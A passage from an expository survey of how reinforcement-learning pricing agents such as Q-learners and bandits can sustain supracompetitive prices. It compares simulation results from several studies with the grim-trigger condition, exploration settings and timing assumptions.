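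For example, Meylahn and Schäfer's formula gives a threshold of 1.18 for the market that den Boer and colleagues studied, even when ε is close to zero, so agents that keep exploring should mostly defect at any discount factor. Den Boer and colleagues found that a constant exploration rate can reduce collusion substantially. Yet when exploration faded, 41 percent of pairs ended in win-stay, lose-shift. This strategy is less stable than always defect, but the noise had become too weak to dislodge the pairs from it.

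Kasberger and colleagues' results also differ from the formula's prediction. At R = 40, the formula gives a threshold of 1.53, but more than half of choices were cooperative at δ = 0.95. Cooperation remained high there even when ε never fell below 5 percent during training, so fading exploration cannot be the whole explanation. Each run ended once the agents' preferred actions had stopped changing for a long time, and it may have ended before continued exploration could disrupt cooperation. Meylahn and Schäfer also did not test their formula at a δ as high as 0.95.

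*The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) reports that when simpler learners do not condition on past play, constant exploration always leads to competition in the long run, while decaying exploration can lead to either competition or collusion. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024) report that for Q-learners without memory, the time to reach competition grows extremely fast as δ approaches 1.

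Agents that need thousands of periods to start colluding may be of little use to the firms that run them. A firm with δ = 0.95 weights profits 100 periods ahead at less than 1 percent of today's, so it should hardly care what its program learns by period 12,308. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learners can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. This objection is weaker if δ is only a setting in the program and the firm is more patient than that setting implies, or if the firm can train the program before using it.

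### When firms choose the settings

In most simulations, researchers give both agents the same α, ε and δ. Real firms would choose these settings separately, each trying to earn the most it can against the other's program. Meylahn and Schäfer accept that time spent cooperating does not amount to collusion unless firms would want to use such programs.

Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, lets two firms choose only their exploration rates, which then stay constant. Their Q-learning agents have no memory, and each firm cares about its average payoff in the long run. Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium of this choice, both firms earn more than the competitive payoff. The proof relies on what a firm can secure by choosing not to explore at all:

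- **If the rival explores,** the firm's agent eventually settles on defecting. The rival's agent still cooperates at random now and then, so the firm earns more than P on average.
- **If the rival does not explore either,** both agents earn more than P in the long run.

A firm can always get more than P in this way, so it would never accept less in equilibrium. The proof does not determine how much more the firms earn. In Conjeaud's simulations, firms tend to explore more than would be best for them jointly. An agent that explores more discovers sooner that defecting is profitable and can exploit its slower rival in the meantime. This gives each firm a reason to raise its exploration rate, which reduces cooperation without eliminating it.

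*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) models designers who choose all three settings. The sellers charge whole-number prices from 0 to 6, the cheaper seller serves the whole market, and each agent sees only its rival's last price. Each designer earns their agent's average profit over 40,000 rounds, including those in which the agent is still learning. Each setting has ten possible values, so a designer has 1,000 options, and the researchers simulated each of the one million pairs of options 40 times.

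Carissimo and colleagues found a single equilibrium, in which both designers choose α = 0.12, ε = 0.278 and δ = 0.22. Prices are then noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The most profitable pairs of settings are all asymmetric, combining a fast learner that explores a lot and has a high δ with a slow learner that explores little and has a low δ. The slow learner earns more. They argue that highly collusive prices therefore require designers to coordinate their settings, which they regard as explicit collusion. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* similarly finds that agents collude only if both firms use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same time.

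Carissimo and colleagues also say that letting exploration decay is not a best response. Their simulations support this only indirectly, because designers could choose only constant exploration rates. A designer who cared only about profits after training would also have less reason to avoid a long period of exploration.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Conjeaud calls any payoff above the competitive one collusive, and the equilibrium that Carissimo and colleagues found would qualify. In both studies, firms that choose for themselves explore a lot, which keeps prices down. In the example market with ε = 0.278, win-stay, lose-shift would be more stable than always defect only if δ were above about 0.90.

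The chosen δ of 0.22 also makes the grim-trigger condition harder to apply. In the price game of Carissimo and colleagues, two sellers that punish undercutting by charging 1 forever would need a δ of at least 0.4 to sustain even a price of 2. The designers weigh all 40,000 rounds equally, so they meet this condition, but the programs they choose do not.

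## Cooperation and high prices without any threat

The agents in Conjeaud's model earn more than the competitive payoff even though they have no memory. Without memory, an agent's Q-table has a single row. In the two-price market, that row holds one estimate for the high price and one for the low price, and the agent charges the price with the higher estimate, regardless of what happened last period.

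A frozen policy of this kind cannot punish, because the agent charges the same price tomorrow whether or not the rival undercuts today. Undercutting therefore raises the rival's profit today by T − R or P − S and doesn't reduce its later profits. This holds at every δ, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. While the agents are still learning, low profits change their estimates and hence their prices, but neither agent has a rule that makes its price depend on what the other did.

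Agents without memory can still cooperate, and the grim-trigger condition cannot explain why. Xu and Zhao trace the finding to Waltman and Kaymak, who reported in 2008 that memoryless Q-learners could collude in a market where firms choose quantities.

### How the agents' errors move together

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how this cooperation can arise. In their game, two players each decide whether to put $2 into a shared pool, which is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2 and split equally. With g = 1.8, the payoffs on the 0-to-1 scale are T = 1, R = 0.9, P = 0.1 and S = 0, the same as in the example market except for a slightly higher R.

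The table shows two agents, A and B, going through one cycle in this game. The learning rate is 0.05 and δ is 0, so each estimate is a weighted average of past profits.

| Period | Prices and profits | A's estimates (high, low) | B's estimates (high, low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Both prefer the high price | 0.900, 0.897 | 0.900, 0.870 |
| 1 | A tries the low price at random and earns 1; B earns 0 | 0.900, 0.902 | 0.855, 0.870 |
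| 2 | Both prefer the low price and earn 0.1 | 0.900, 0.862 | 0.855, 0.832 |
| 3 | Both prefer the high price and earn 0.9 | 0.900, 0.862 | 0.857, 0.832 |

A's estimate for the low price starts close to 0.9 because A has tried that price before, each time against a rival charging the high price. One more success makes A switch to the low price. B has just earned nothing at the high price, so it switches too. Both then earn 0.1, and their estimates for the low price drop at once. Their estimates for the high price don't change, because an agent revises only the estimate for the price it charges. A never learns that the high price earns 0 against a rival charging the low price, because B returns to the high price when A does. Later experiments slowly raise the estimates for the low price, and the cycle starts again.

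Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. Neither agent retaliates, though from outside the pattern looks like a short price war followed by a truce. Each agent overestimates the value of the high price, and the two errors persist because the agents change prices at almost the same time.

To find out when coupling occurs, they let the updates become ever smaller and more frequent, until the estimates follow a smooth path, and they assume that both agents start with the same estimates. Coupling is then possible only if the exploration rate satisfies

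ε < 1 − √((2−g)/g).

At g = 1.8 the limit is two thirds, far above the 10 percent or less that most researchers use. Above the limit, the agents always end up defecting, while below it some starting estimates lead to defection and others to the cycle. By the formula for the cycle, both agents prefer the high price about 99 percent of the time at ε = 0.1.

In this family of games, (2−g)/g equals the grim-trigger threshold, (T−R)/(T−P). The requirement for coupling is therefore (1−ε)² > (T−R)/(T−P), which is the grim-trigger condition with (1−ε)² in place of the discount factor δ. The requirement does not depend on δ. The match may not extend to other payoffs, since in these games defecting gains the same amount whatever the rival does. But an experimenter who varied g and saw cooperation appear as the grim-trigger threshold fell could easily attribute the cooperation to a threat that the agents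 cannot make.

Varying δ should reveal the difference, but the simulations do not fit the formula well at ordinary learning rates. Xu and Zhao lowered δ from 0.99 to 0.01 and found much less cooperation in games with g up to 1.6, where the formula predicts no change. Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.00001 should have increased cooperation in these games, but it also reduced it.

### Updating the prices an agent did not charge

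Coupling depends on agents learning about their two prices at different speeds. At ε = 0.1, an agent that prefers the high price updates its estimate of what that price earns in 95 percent of periods, and its estimate for the low price in only 5 percent. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that an agent that updates all its estimates at the same speed will learn to defect in any prisoner's dilemma. One way to equalize the speeds is to calculate, after each period, what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and to update those estimates too. Computer scientists call this synchronous updating. Ordinary Q-learning is asynchronous because it updates only the estimate for the price charged.

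Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared asynchronous and synchronous updating in simulations published in 2024. As Banchio and Mantegazza describe the set-up, two sellers with a unit cost of 2 chose among 100 prices up to 10, and the cheaper seller served the whole market. The agents never explored. They settled on prices well above the competitive level of between 2 and 2.2 when updating was asynchronous, but priced competitively when it was synchronous.

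Banchio and Mantegazza use a two-price version to show why. Two sellers with no costs each charge either 2 or 0.5. Each earns 1 if both charge 2 and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. Suppose both agents rate the high price at 1 and the low price at 0.9.

- **Asynchronous updating:** Both charge 2 and earn 1, which confirms their estimate for that price. They never revise the 0.9, so they charge 2 forever.
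- **Synchronous updating:** Both charge 2, but each also calculates that 0.5 would have earned 1.25. The estimate for the low price rises from 0.9 past 1, and both switch. At the low price, each calculates that charging 2 would have earned nothing, so the estimate for the high price falls towards zero and neither agent returns to it.

The grim-trigger threshold for δ in this small market is 0.4. Asker and colleagues set δ to 0, where the threat of future punishment has no effect, and prices still stayed high.

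Xu and Zhao prove that synchronous updating leads to the competitive price from any starting table, even without exploration, in a class of games with only one equilibrium. The class includes the prisoner's dilemma and markets where the cheapest seller takes all the customers. But in an auction simulation with several equilibria, Decarolis and colleagues found that synchronous updating made bidders compete less. Synchronous updating also requires a seller to know its rival's price and estimate what it would have sold at every other price, and a real seller may lack that information.

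### What happens in the long run

Memoryless agents in these games can settle at any shared price if exploration stops. Xu and Zhao prove that if exploration continues at a very low constant rate ε, the agents spend almost all their time at the competitive price in the long run. Only the competitive outcome is stochastically stable, meaning that its share of the time does not shrink to zero as ε does.

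The proof depends on how many random moves are needed to leave each outcome. When both agents price low and have accurate estimates, an agent that tries the high price alone earns S and returns to the low price. They leave the low price only if both try the high price in the same period, which has a probability proportional to ε². From any higher price, a series of undercuts by one agent at a time is enough to reach the competitive price, and each undercut has a probability proportional to ε. As ε shrinks, moves away from the competitive price therefore become rare much faster than moves towards it.

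The fall can take an extremely long time because random moves also create errors. At δ = 0.95, an agent that has long earned 0.8 a period values its price at 16. If it tries a price that earns nothing, the target for that price is still 0 + 0.95 × 16 = 15.2, because the update is calculated as if the agent will return to its best price afterwards. A bad price then looks almost as good as the best one. When two agents in a market with many prices undercut each other, they eventually reach one of these overrated prices, earn little, and both jump back up. This corrects the estimate for that price, but further exploration inflates it again.

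Xu and Zhao model this as a random walk towards the competitive price. The time needed to reach that price grows in proportion to the distance if corrections outpace inflation, and exponentially otherwise. In their simulations with 100 prices, stopping one of the two agents from trying unprofitable prices was enough for corrections to outpace inflation, and prices became competitive in a manageable time. With unrestricted exploration and a high δ, the time to reach competitive prices first rose as they made learning slower, then fell sharply, and then rose again.

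The same calculation applies to the prisoner's dilemma. At g = 1.87, defecting against a cooperator yields a payoff only 7 percent higher than cooperating, yet slow learners (α = 0.005) that explored very rarely still ended up defecting. This is consistent with Banchio and Mantegazza's proof, because they hold the exploration rate ε fixed and let the learning rate approach zero, whereas Xu and Zhao hold the learning rate fixed and let ε approach zero. With a positive learning rate, the two agents' estimates eventually diverge by chance, and once both agents defect, they seldom return to cooperation.

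The result also depends on how agents explore. Xu and Zhao assume that exploring agents try all prices about equally often, even as exploration becomes rarer. Under logit (softmax) exploration, an agent tries a price less often the lower it rates that price. Two agents that rate undercutting very poorly therefore hardly ever undercut, which protects cooperation. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, derives a closed-form relation between the learning rate and the payoffs that determines whether memoryless agents end up cooperating or defecting as they stop exploring. According to the summary in *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026), agents using logit exploration cooperate only if they learn fast enough.

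One reason faster learning helps may be that agents need to try the high price together fewer times before they prefer it. In the example market with δ = 0, agents that have defected for a long time estimate the value of the high price at about 0. If both happen to try it in the same period, each raises that estimate to 0.8α, where α is the learning rate. This exceeds the 0.1 they earn by defecting only if α is above 0.125. Slower learners must happen to try the high price together several times.

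*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) studies learners that test their beliefs and explore less when they expect to do well. In the simplest case, these learners spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that maximise the worst-off player's payoff. This could favour cooperation over constant defection, but only in a game where cooperating is already close to an equilibrium.

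### Learners that only track averages

Bandit algorithms are simpler than Q-learning. They record the average profit that each price has earned and have no discount factor to put into the grim-trigger condition. Firms use them because they are easy to set up and work well. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan study pairs of competing bandits that have no information that a rival exists.

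The outcome depends on how often the two agents charge the same price in the same period, which the researchers call synchronicity. In the example market, suppose the rival matches an agent's price in a share s of periods, whichever price the agent charges. The high price then earns 0.8s on average, and the low price earns 0.1s + (1 − s), or 1 − 0.9s. The high price looks better when s is above 0.59. If the rival's choices are unrelated to the agent's own, the low price always looks better.

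Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms, a standard type of bandit, choose the price with the highest total of average past profit and a bonus for prices they have seldom tried. They make no random choices, so two identical copies that start alike charge the same price in every period. Each therefore compares only the profit when both charge the high price (R) with the profit when both charge the low price (P). Douglas and colleagues prove that pairs of such deterministic bandits always end up at the high price. Small differences between the agents, for example in how they break ties, may not prevent this. Random choices lead the agents to charge different prices in some periods, which is why bandits that never stop exploring at random end up competing.

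Hansen, Misra and Pai found in 2021 that UCB agents could reach supracompetitive prices because the agents' experiments coincided. The result was sensitive to noise in profits, as one would expect if it depends on the experiments coinciding.

A firm that tests bandits without a rival would have reason to pick one that can collude. Deterministic bandits and those whose exploration fades eventually find the best action in such tests, while one that never stops exploring at random keeps trying inferior prices. Brown and MacKay have proposed banning pricing software that bases its prices on competitors' prices. The bandits that can collude would comply with such a ban and could still keep prices high.

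### High prices that lock in

Agents with memory can also charge high prices without a threat. Chica and colleagues study firms whose agents remember last period's prices, explore by softmax for a fixed time and then always charge the price they rate highest. They prove that all the firms will charge a particular high price forever if two conditions hold for every firm when exploration ends:

1. The firm rates the high price above all others, both after the prices just charged and after a period in which everyone charged the high price.
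2. After everyone has charged the high price, the firm's estimate for any other price is at most R/(1−δ), the value of earning the collusive profit forever.

In the example market at δ = 0.95, R/(1−δ) is 16. Suppose that after mutual high pricing both agents value the high price at 10 and undercutting at 9. They keep charging the high price, so their estimate of its value rises towards 16 while their estimate for undercutting stays at 9. If the estimates were instead 18 and 17, the first would fall towards 16, and the agents would undercut once it dropped below 17. Both conditions depend on the agents' estimates, so they can hold even when undercutting would be profitable.

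Agents can reach such estimates by luck. Suppose every entry starts at zero and both agents charge the high price throughout the exploration phase. Their estimate for the high price becomes positive, while their estimate for undercutting stays at zero because neither has tried it. With two sellers, two prices and two periods of exploration, the chance of this is at least 1 in 16. A longer exploration phase leaves more time for an undercut, but the agents also come to prefer the high price more strongly. With α = 0.15, δ = 0.95 and a softmax temperature of 0.1 (lower temperatures favour the better-rated price more strongly), the lower bound on this chance in the example market levels off at just under 3 percent as exploration lengthens.

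By the same argument, the agents can also get stuck at the competitive price, because the only property of the high price that the proof uses is that it earns a profit. With two periods of exploration, the bound for the low price is also 1 in 16. The price the agents end up charging depends on which prices they happened to try. Rothschild showed a version of this problem for a single seller in 1974. Even a seller that experiments optimally may settle on the wrong price, because it learns about a price only by charging it.

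These probabilities show that lock-in can happen, but Chica and colleagues do not present them as estimates of how often it does. The probabilities cover only one route to the high price. A second theorem starts from random estimates, but it requires the learning rates used during exploration to add up to less than a quarter, so at α = 0.15 it allows at most one period of exploration. Most simulated agents explore for much longer. After that much experience, agents may have a low estimate for undercutting because they tried it and their rivals responded with low prices, rather than because they never tried it.

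Chica and colleagues also work out when agents learn grim trigger. All agents must have charged the high price in the last period of exploration. After that outcome, the high price must have the highest estimated value, and all other estimates must be below R/(1−δ). After every other outcome, the competitive price must have the highest estimated value. From then on, the agents' policy is exactly grim trigger. This policy is subgame-perfect if the grim-trigger condition also holds, but the condition does not affect whether agents learn it. Agents could therefore learn grim trigger in a game where δ is too low for it to be an equilibrium.

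If the high price is instead the highest-rated after every outcome, the agents will keep charging it even when a rival undercuts them. Chica and colleagues call this naive collusion and show that it is an equilibrium only if charging the high price is already an equilibrium of the one-shot game. In a third type of policy, agents return to the competitive price after an undercut and then raise their prices back up step by step. With only two prices, this policy is win-stay, lose-shift.

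All three produce the same prices because no one undercuts after exploration ends, so the only way to tell which one the agents have learned is to inspect their tables or force an undercut. The lucky agents that never tried undercutting differ from all three because they have no experience of most situations. After a forced undercut, they would choose at random among prices, since they rate them all at zero.

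### Too little exploration or a real threat

In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Abada and Lambin argued that apparent collusion between Q-learners comes from imperfect exploration, not from sophisticated algorithms. Lambin developed the argument in 2024 by simplifying learning into a phase where agents act entirely at random and a phase where they do not explore at all.

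In the example market, this can produce high prices without memory. At δ = 0.95, each agent learns during a long random phase that the low price is worth 11 and the high price 10.85, because its rival charges each price half the time. When exploration stops, both charge the low price and earn only 0.1 per period. At a learning rate of 0.15, the estimate for the low price falls below 10.85 after three periods. If the two tables are alike, both agents then switch to the high price together, earn 0.8 per period and never go back. They had underestimated the high price for a market in which both charge it, but they now also greatly underestimate undercutting, which would be worth 20 if done in every period against a rival that always charges the high price.

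Lambin stresses that both agents have to experiment at the same time. If only one does, it can break up any high price by undercutting, but it cannot gain by moving away from the competitive price on its own. Xu and Zhao describe a test of this in which an established seller experimented only before a competitor entered the market, the competitor experimented only afterwards, and prices became competitive. Real firms seldom launch new pricing software on the same day, so simulations in which both agents start learning together may overstate this kind of collusion.

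Calvano and his co-authors responded in 2023 by separating two kinds of high price. As Chica and colleagues summarise the distinction, collusion is genuine if a scheme of reward and punishment sustains it, and spurious if the algorithms have failed to find a profitable undercut. Frozen policies without memory and agents that have never tried undercutting can only collude spuriously. Agents with memory may do either. On this distinction, Abada and Lambin's explanation is right for some high prices but not all.

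Banchio and Mantegazza nevertheless count coupling as collusion, because its price patterns look like those of sellers who punish each other but cannot observe each other's prices perfectly. Customers pay the high price whether or not a threat of punishment supports it. Without that threat, though, the high price is easier to end, because a firm that discovers the threat is missing gains by undercutting.

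More exploration should therefore remove spurious collusion and leave genuine collusion in place. When Kasberger and colleagues had their agents explore more, cooperation fell in some games but rose in those where it was most valuable. Insufficient exploration can explain much of the cooperation that disappeared in the first group of games, but not the increase in the second.

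## Simulated pricing markets and the discount factor

When sellers can choose among many prices, the grim-trigger condition has to be worked out separately for each price they might share.

Let R(p) be the profit each seller earns when both charge p. T(p) is the most that one of them can earn by charging something else while the other stays at p, and P is the profit at the competitive price. The derivation is otherwise the same, and grim trigger can sustain p if

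δ ≥ [T(p) − R(p)] / [T(p) − P].

In words, the threshold is deviation profit minus collusive profit, divided by deviation profit minus competitive profit.

Two sellers of identical goods can sustain any price above cost, up to the monopoly price, if their δ is above the threshold of 1/2, but none of these prices if it is below.

With differentiated goods and continuous prices, sellers can sustain some price above the competitive one at any positive δ. Suppose both raise their prices from the competitive level by a small amount h. Each seller's profit rises in proportion to h, because its rival now charges more. The extra profit from undercutting grows only with h², because each seller's price is still close to its best reply. As h shrinks, the gain from undercutting therefore falls faster than the loss from returning to competitive prices, and the minimum δ needed to sustain the increase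 approaches zero. In such a market, δ determines how high a price sellers can sustain, not whether they can collude.

### The thresholds in the standard market

In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, a seller charging p₁ against a rival charging p₂ sells

q₁ = e^((a−p₁)/μ) / [e^((a−p₁)/μ) + e^((a−p₂)/μ) + 1].

Economists call this logit demand. Both goods have quality a = 2, and the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. The parameter μ = 0.25 measures how different the goods are, and customers switch more readily to the cheaper one when μ is smaller. Each unit costs c = 1 to make, so firm 1's profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁.

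At the monopoly price of 1.925, each seller serves 36.5 percent of customers and earns 0.3375. The best undercut is a price of 1.662, which attracts 62.2 percent of customers and earns 0.4117. At the competitive price of 1.473, each seller earns 0.2229. The threshold at the monopoly price is therefore

(0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) = 0.39.

The same calculation gives the thresholds for lower prices. The last column shows the profit gain, which is how far profit has risen from the competitive level (0 percent) towards the monopoly level (100 percent).

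| Shared price | Profit from sharing it | Profit from the best undercut | Threshold for δ | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.500 | 0.2342 | 0.2344 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 1.600 | 0.2725 | 0.2777 | 0.10 | 43% |
| 1.700 | 0.3042 | 0.3214 | 0.17 | 71% |
| 1.800 | 0.3266 | 0.3636 | 0.26 | 91% |
| 1.925 | 0.3375 | 0.4117 | 0.39 | 100% |

Sellers with little patience can capture most of the monopoly profit. A price of 1.7 is halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, but it yields 71 percent of the profit gain and requires a δ of only 0.17.

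Pricing below the competitive level would be a harsher threat than grim trigger, but the simulated agents cannot charge less than 1.43. If a rival charged that price forever, an undercutter could earn a profit of at most about 0.204, and the discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price would fall only to 0.36.

### What the agents earned

Earlier simulations had found high prices among Q-learning sellers, but Calvano and colleagues were the first to examine the strategies behind them in detail. Most later studies start from their market, in which two agents choose among 15 prices, remember one period and explore less over time. They combined 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 with 100 rates of decline in exploration, and ran 1,000 sessions for each experiment. At δ = 0.95, the average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent across all combinations.

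At the setting the researchers studied most closely (α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004), the gain was 85 percent. In 64 percent of sessions both agents settled on constant prices, though they charged the same price in only 28 percent. The other sessions ended in price cycles, mostly of two periods. In about half of all sessions, each agent's strategy was a best reply to the other's, given the prices they had settled on. When the researchers forced one agent to undercut, the other cut its price too, and both returned to their old prices within several periods. Later work disputes whether this response deters undercutting.

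Profit gains look larger than the corresponding price increases because profit changes little near the monopoly price. In a replication with 1,024 pairs, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured an average collusion index of 0.668, which places prices two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Two sellers that both charged the corresponding price, about 1.775, would have a profit gain of 87 percent. The two studies therefore agree closely, although their headline figures are 85 percent and 67 percent.

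### Lowering the discount factor

Grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price when δ is at least 0.39, so agents with δ = 0.95 should be patient enough to charge it. If they did as well as grim trigger allows, their profit gain would stay at 100 percent until δ fell to 0.39 and then decline slowly. At δ = 0.35, grim trigger can still sustain a price of about 1.886, which yields 99 percent of the gain.

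Calvano and colleagues report that the agents' profit gain declined smoothly as they lowered δ, starting well before the monopoly price became unsustainable, and had dropped to 16 percent at δ = 0.35. Even this figure overstates the collusion, because the competitive price lies between two of the 15 available prices, and rounding it up would by itself produce a gain of about 12 percent. Two sellers could sustain a shared price with a 16 percent profit gain at a δ of only about 0.03.

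Milder punishments than grim trigger require more patience, but their use cannot account for a drop this large. Calvano and colleagues never observed grim trigger, and the price cuts they did observe usually ended after five to seven periods. Yet even a one-period return to the competitive price after an undercut could sustain a price of about 1.80 at δ = 0.35, for a gain of 90 percent.

When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ below 0.35, the profit gain rose again slightly. The grim-trigger condition implies the opposite, since less patient sellers can sustain only lower prices. The researchers suggest that δ also affects how fast the agents learn. An agent that earns π in every period has an estimate of about π/(1−δ), and each update adds απ of new profit, which gives new profit a relative weight of α(1−δ). With α = 0.15, this weight rises from 0.0075 at δ = 0.95 to 0.0975 at δ = 0.35, so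 the less patient agents replace old information 13 times as fast. This can disrupt learning while a rival is still exploring heavily. Because δ changes both patience and learning speed, the simulations don't isolate the effect of patience, even in the range where profits rise with δ as theory suggests.

The profit gain starts to fall as δ gets very close to 1. The grim-trigger condition does not predict this decline, since it sets only a minimum for δ. Calvano and colleagues attribute it to a well-known failure of Q-learning at such values. Yet firms that reprice often should have discount factors in this range. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, calculates that even a δ of 0.99 per half-hour implies a yearly discount factor of about 10⁻⁷⁷.

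### More sellers and closer substitutes

Theory also predicts that collusion becomes harder with more sellers. The next table compares the thresholds at the monopoly price with the profit gains that Calvano and colleagues measured at δ = 0.95. μ is zero for identical goods.

| Market | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Threshold for δ | Measured profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.39 | 85% |
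| Three sellers | 1.370 | 2.000 | 0.49 | 64% |
| Four sellers | 1.331 | 2.054 | 0.56 | 56% |
| Two sellers, identical goods | 1.000 | 2.000 | 0.50 | over 77% |

The monopoly price is sustainable in all four markets, so the condition alone doesn't explain why profits differ. But as the number of sellers increases, the threshold rises and the profit gain falls. This fits the weaker claim that agents collude more where the condition holds by a wider margin.

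Part of this fall comes from learning rather than incentives. An agent's Q-table grows from 3,375 entries with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four, while total exploration stays the same. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore for longer and learn more slowly, the gain rose to nearly 75 percent. This is close to the gain for two sellers of identical goods, who face almost the same threshold as the three sellers.

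The effect of product differentiation is less clear in theory, because when goods are closer substitutes, an undercut attracts more customers but the price war that follows is also more costly. In this market the threshold falls from 0.44 at μ = 0.5 to 0.39 at μ = 0.25, then rises to 0.50 for identical goods (μ = 0). The agents' profit gain fell slightly as the goods became closer substitutes, which matches the theory only between μ = 0.25 and 0, where the threshold rises.

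Differences between the sellers had little effect on collusion. Economists usually expect unequal costs to impede it, because the sellers must agree on how to share the profit as well as on a price. When one seller's unit cost was a quarter of the other's, the gain was still 71 percent, and the less efficient seller received a disproportionate share of it. Random entry and exit by one of the sellers reduced the gain more than any other change, to less than 60 percent.

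### Settings that do not appear in the condition

The grim-trigger condition depends only on profits and δ, but the agents' profits also varied with their learning settings. The gain was largest when the learning rate was low and exploration faded slowly, but it shrank if the rate was too low or exploration faded too slowly. Raising the number of available prices from 15 to 100 lowered the gain to 70 percent, probably in part because exploration was again not increased to match the larger Q-table.

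Exploration that never fades can have the opposite effect, as it did in the two-price games. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a study in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude at all. The survey also finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing.

The starting values in the Q-table also affected the gain. It was lowest, though still well above 70 percent, when the agents started with values based on competitive pricing or on grim trigger. With very high ("optimistic") starting values and no random exploration, the agents colluded almost perfectly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that Calvano and his co-authors later classified the high prices produced by optimistic starting values as spurious.

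The agents behaved almost competitively in two tests where high prices could not be an equilibrium, one with their memory removed and one with δ set to zero. Their gains without memory were small, whereas the memoryless agents described in the previous section cooperated. Those agents often explored at a constant rate or not at all.

### When sellers take turns

Two programs rarely change their prices at the same moment. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) simulated sellers that take turns setting prices, using a model that the economists Maskin and Tirole published in 1988. Each agent reacts only to its rival's current price, so it needs no memory of earlier periods. The goods are identical, production is free, and the cheaper seller serves the whole market, where demand at price p is 1 − p. If both sellers charge the monopoly price of 0.5, each earns 0.125 per period.

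Permanent low prices are not a credible threat in this model if the sellers are patient. A seller stuck at a price just above cost could jump to a high price, briefly lose its sales, and earn more once its rival raised its price too. Klein therefore uses a price cycle, rather than the lowest price, as the competitive benchmark. In this cycle, the sellers undercut each other step by step until one of them raises its price again. The cycle yields a profit of about 0.061 per period.

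Klein ran 1,000 pairs of agents for 500,000 periods each, with seven possible prices (0, 1/6, 2/6, ..., 1), δ = 0.95 and α = 0.3. In 667 runs the agents reached an equilibrium with profits above the benchmark, and in 241 of these they shared the monopoly price. At low discount factors, the agents reached the one-shot equilibrium. Profits rose with δ until δ came too close to 1, when learning broke down. The simultaneous market showed the same rise and the same reversal near 1.

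With 25 prices, hardly any runs reached an equilibrium. Most ended in price cycles in which the same seller always made the costly jump back up while its rival benefited. Average profits stayed above the benchmark. A likely reason for the lack of equilibria is that the agents find it harder to coordinate when they have more prices to choose from. Stronger incentives to undercut are unlikely to be the main reason, because the best undercut at the monopoly price earns 0.222 for one period on the coarse grid and 0.248 on the fine one, a small difference for sellers with a δ of 0.95.

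### When sellers update at random times

Sellers may also change their prices at irregular times. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, gave each agent a random clock that determines when it can change its price. A parameter q sets the probability that when one agent updates, the other does so at the same moment. At q = 1 they always update together, and at q = 0 they practically never do. (Asynchronous here refers to the timing of price changes, not to which Q-values an agent revises.)

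In theory, this timing should make little difference to sellers that can see each other's current prices. A seller that undercuts its rival earns extra profit until the rival next updates. If both update at the same rate, that takes one update interval on average, whether their clocks are linked or independent, so the grim-trigger condition barely changes.

The researchers tested three kinds of agent in versions of the market of Calvano and colleagues:

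- **Agents that see the rival's current price.** Their profit gain remained very high even at q = 0, as the theory suggests.
- **Agents that see only the rival's average price since their own last update.** They needed a high q to collude. At low values of q, their profits were barely above those of agents that priced at random. An average can hide the timing and size of an undercut, whereas the grim-trigger condition assumes that sellers observe each other's prices.
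- **Agents without memory.** They colluded when they updated together but earned roughly competitive profits at q = 0.

The memoryless agents failed because their cooperation depends on both returning to the high price at the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues showed this by letting two such agents update simultaneously 100,000 times and then making them update at different times. An agent that raised its price then faced a rival still charging the low one, and soon both defected most of the time.

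The results for the first two kinds of agent come from only ten runs per value of q, so small differences in results across values of q may be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of agent at q = 0 is much larger.

Klein and Conjeaud et al. draw opposite conclusions about regulation. In Klein's model, making firms change prices simultaneously would prevent collusion as long as their programs could not use past prices. But the memoryless agents in Conjeaud et al. collude under these conditions. Conjeaud et al. cite Western Australia, where the law has required petrol stations to change prices once a day at the same time since 2001, and where most academic studies find evidence of higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany made petrol prices equally public without fixing when stations could change them, and competition increased. The comparison supports their argument, but the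 two markets differ in other ways, and the Australian rule predates the learning algorithms in these simulations.

### Faster learners without a discount factor

Agents in Calvano and colleagues' market typically need between 400,000 and several million periods to settle. Frick tested whether agents using a more modern method, soft actor-critic, could collude sooner in the same market. Soft actor-critic uses neural networks instead of a Q-table, so experience with one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices. The agents choose from a continuous range of prices and explore more where they are less certain.

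Frick's agents maximise their average profit per period and have no discount factor. For such an agent, a permanent loss outweighs any one-time gain from undercutting, as in the limit where δ approaches 1. Grim trigger could therefore sustain the monopoly price.

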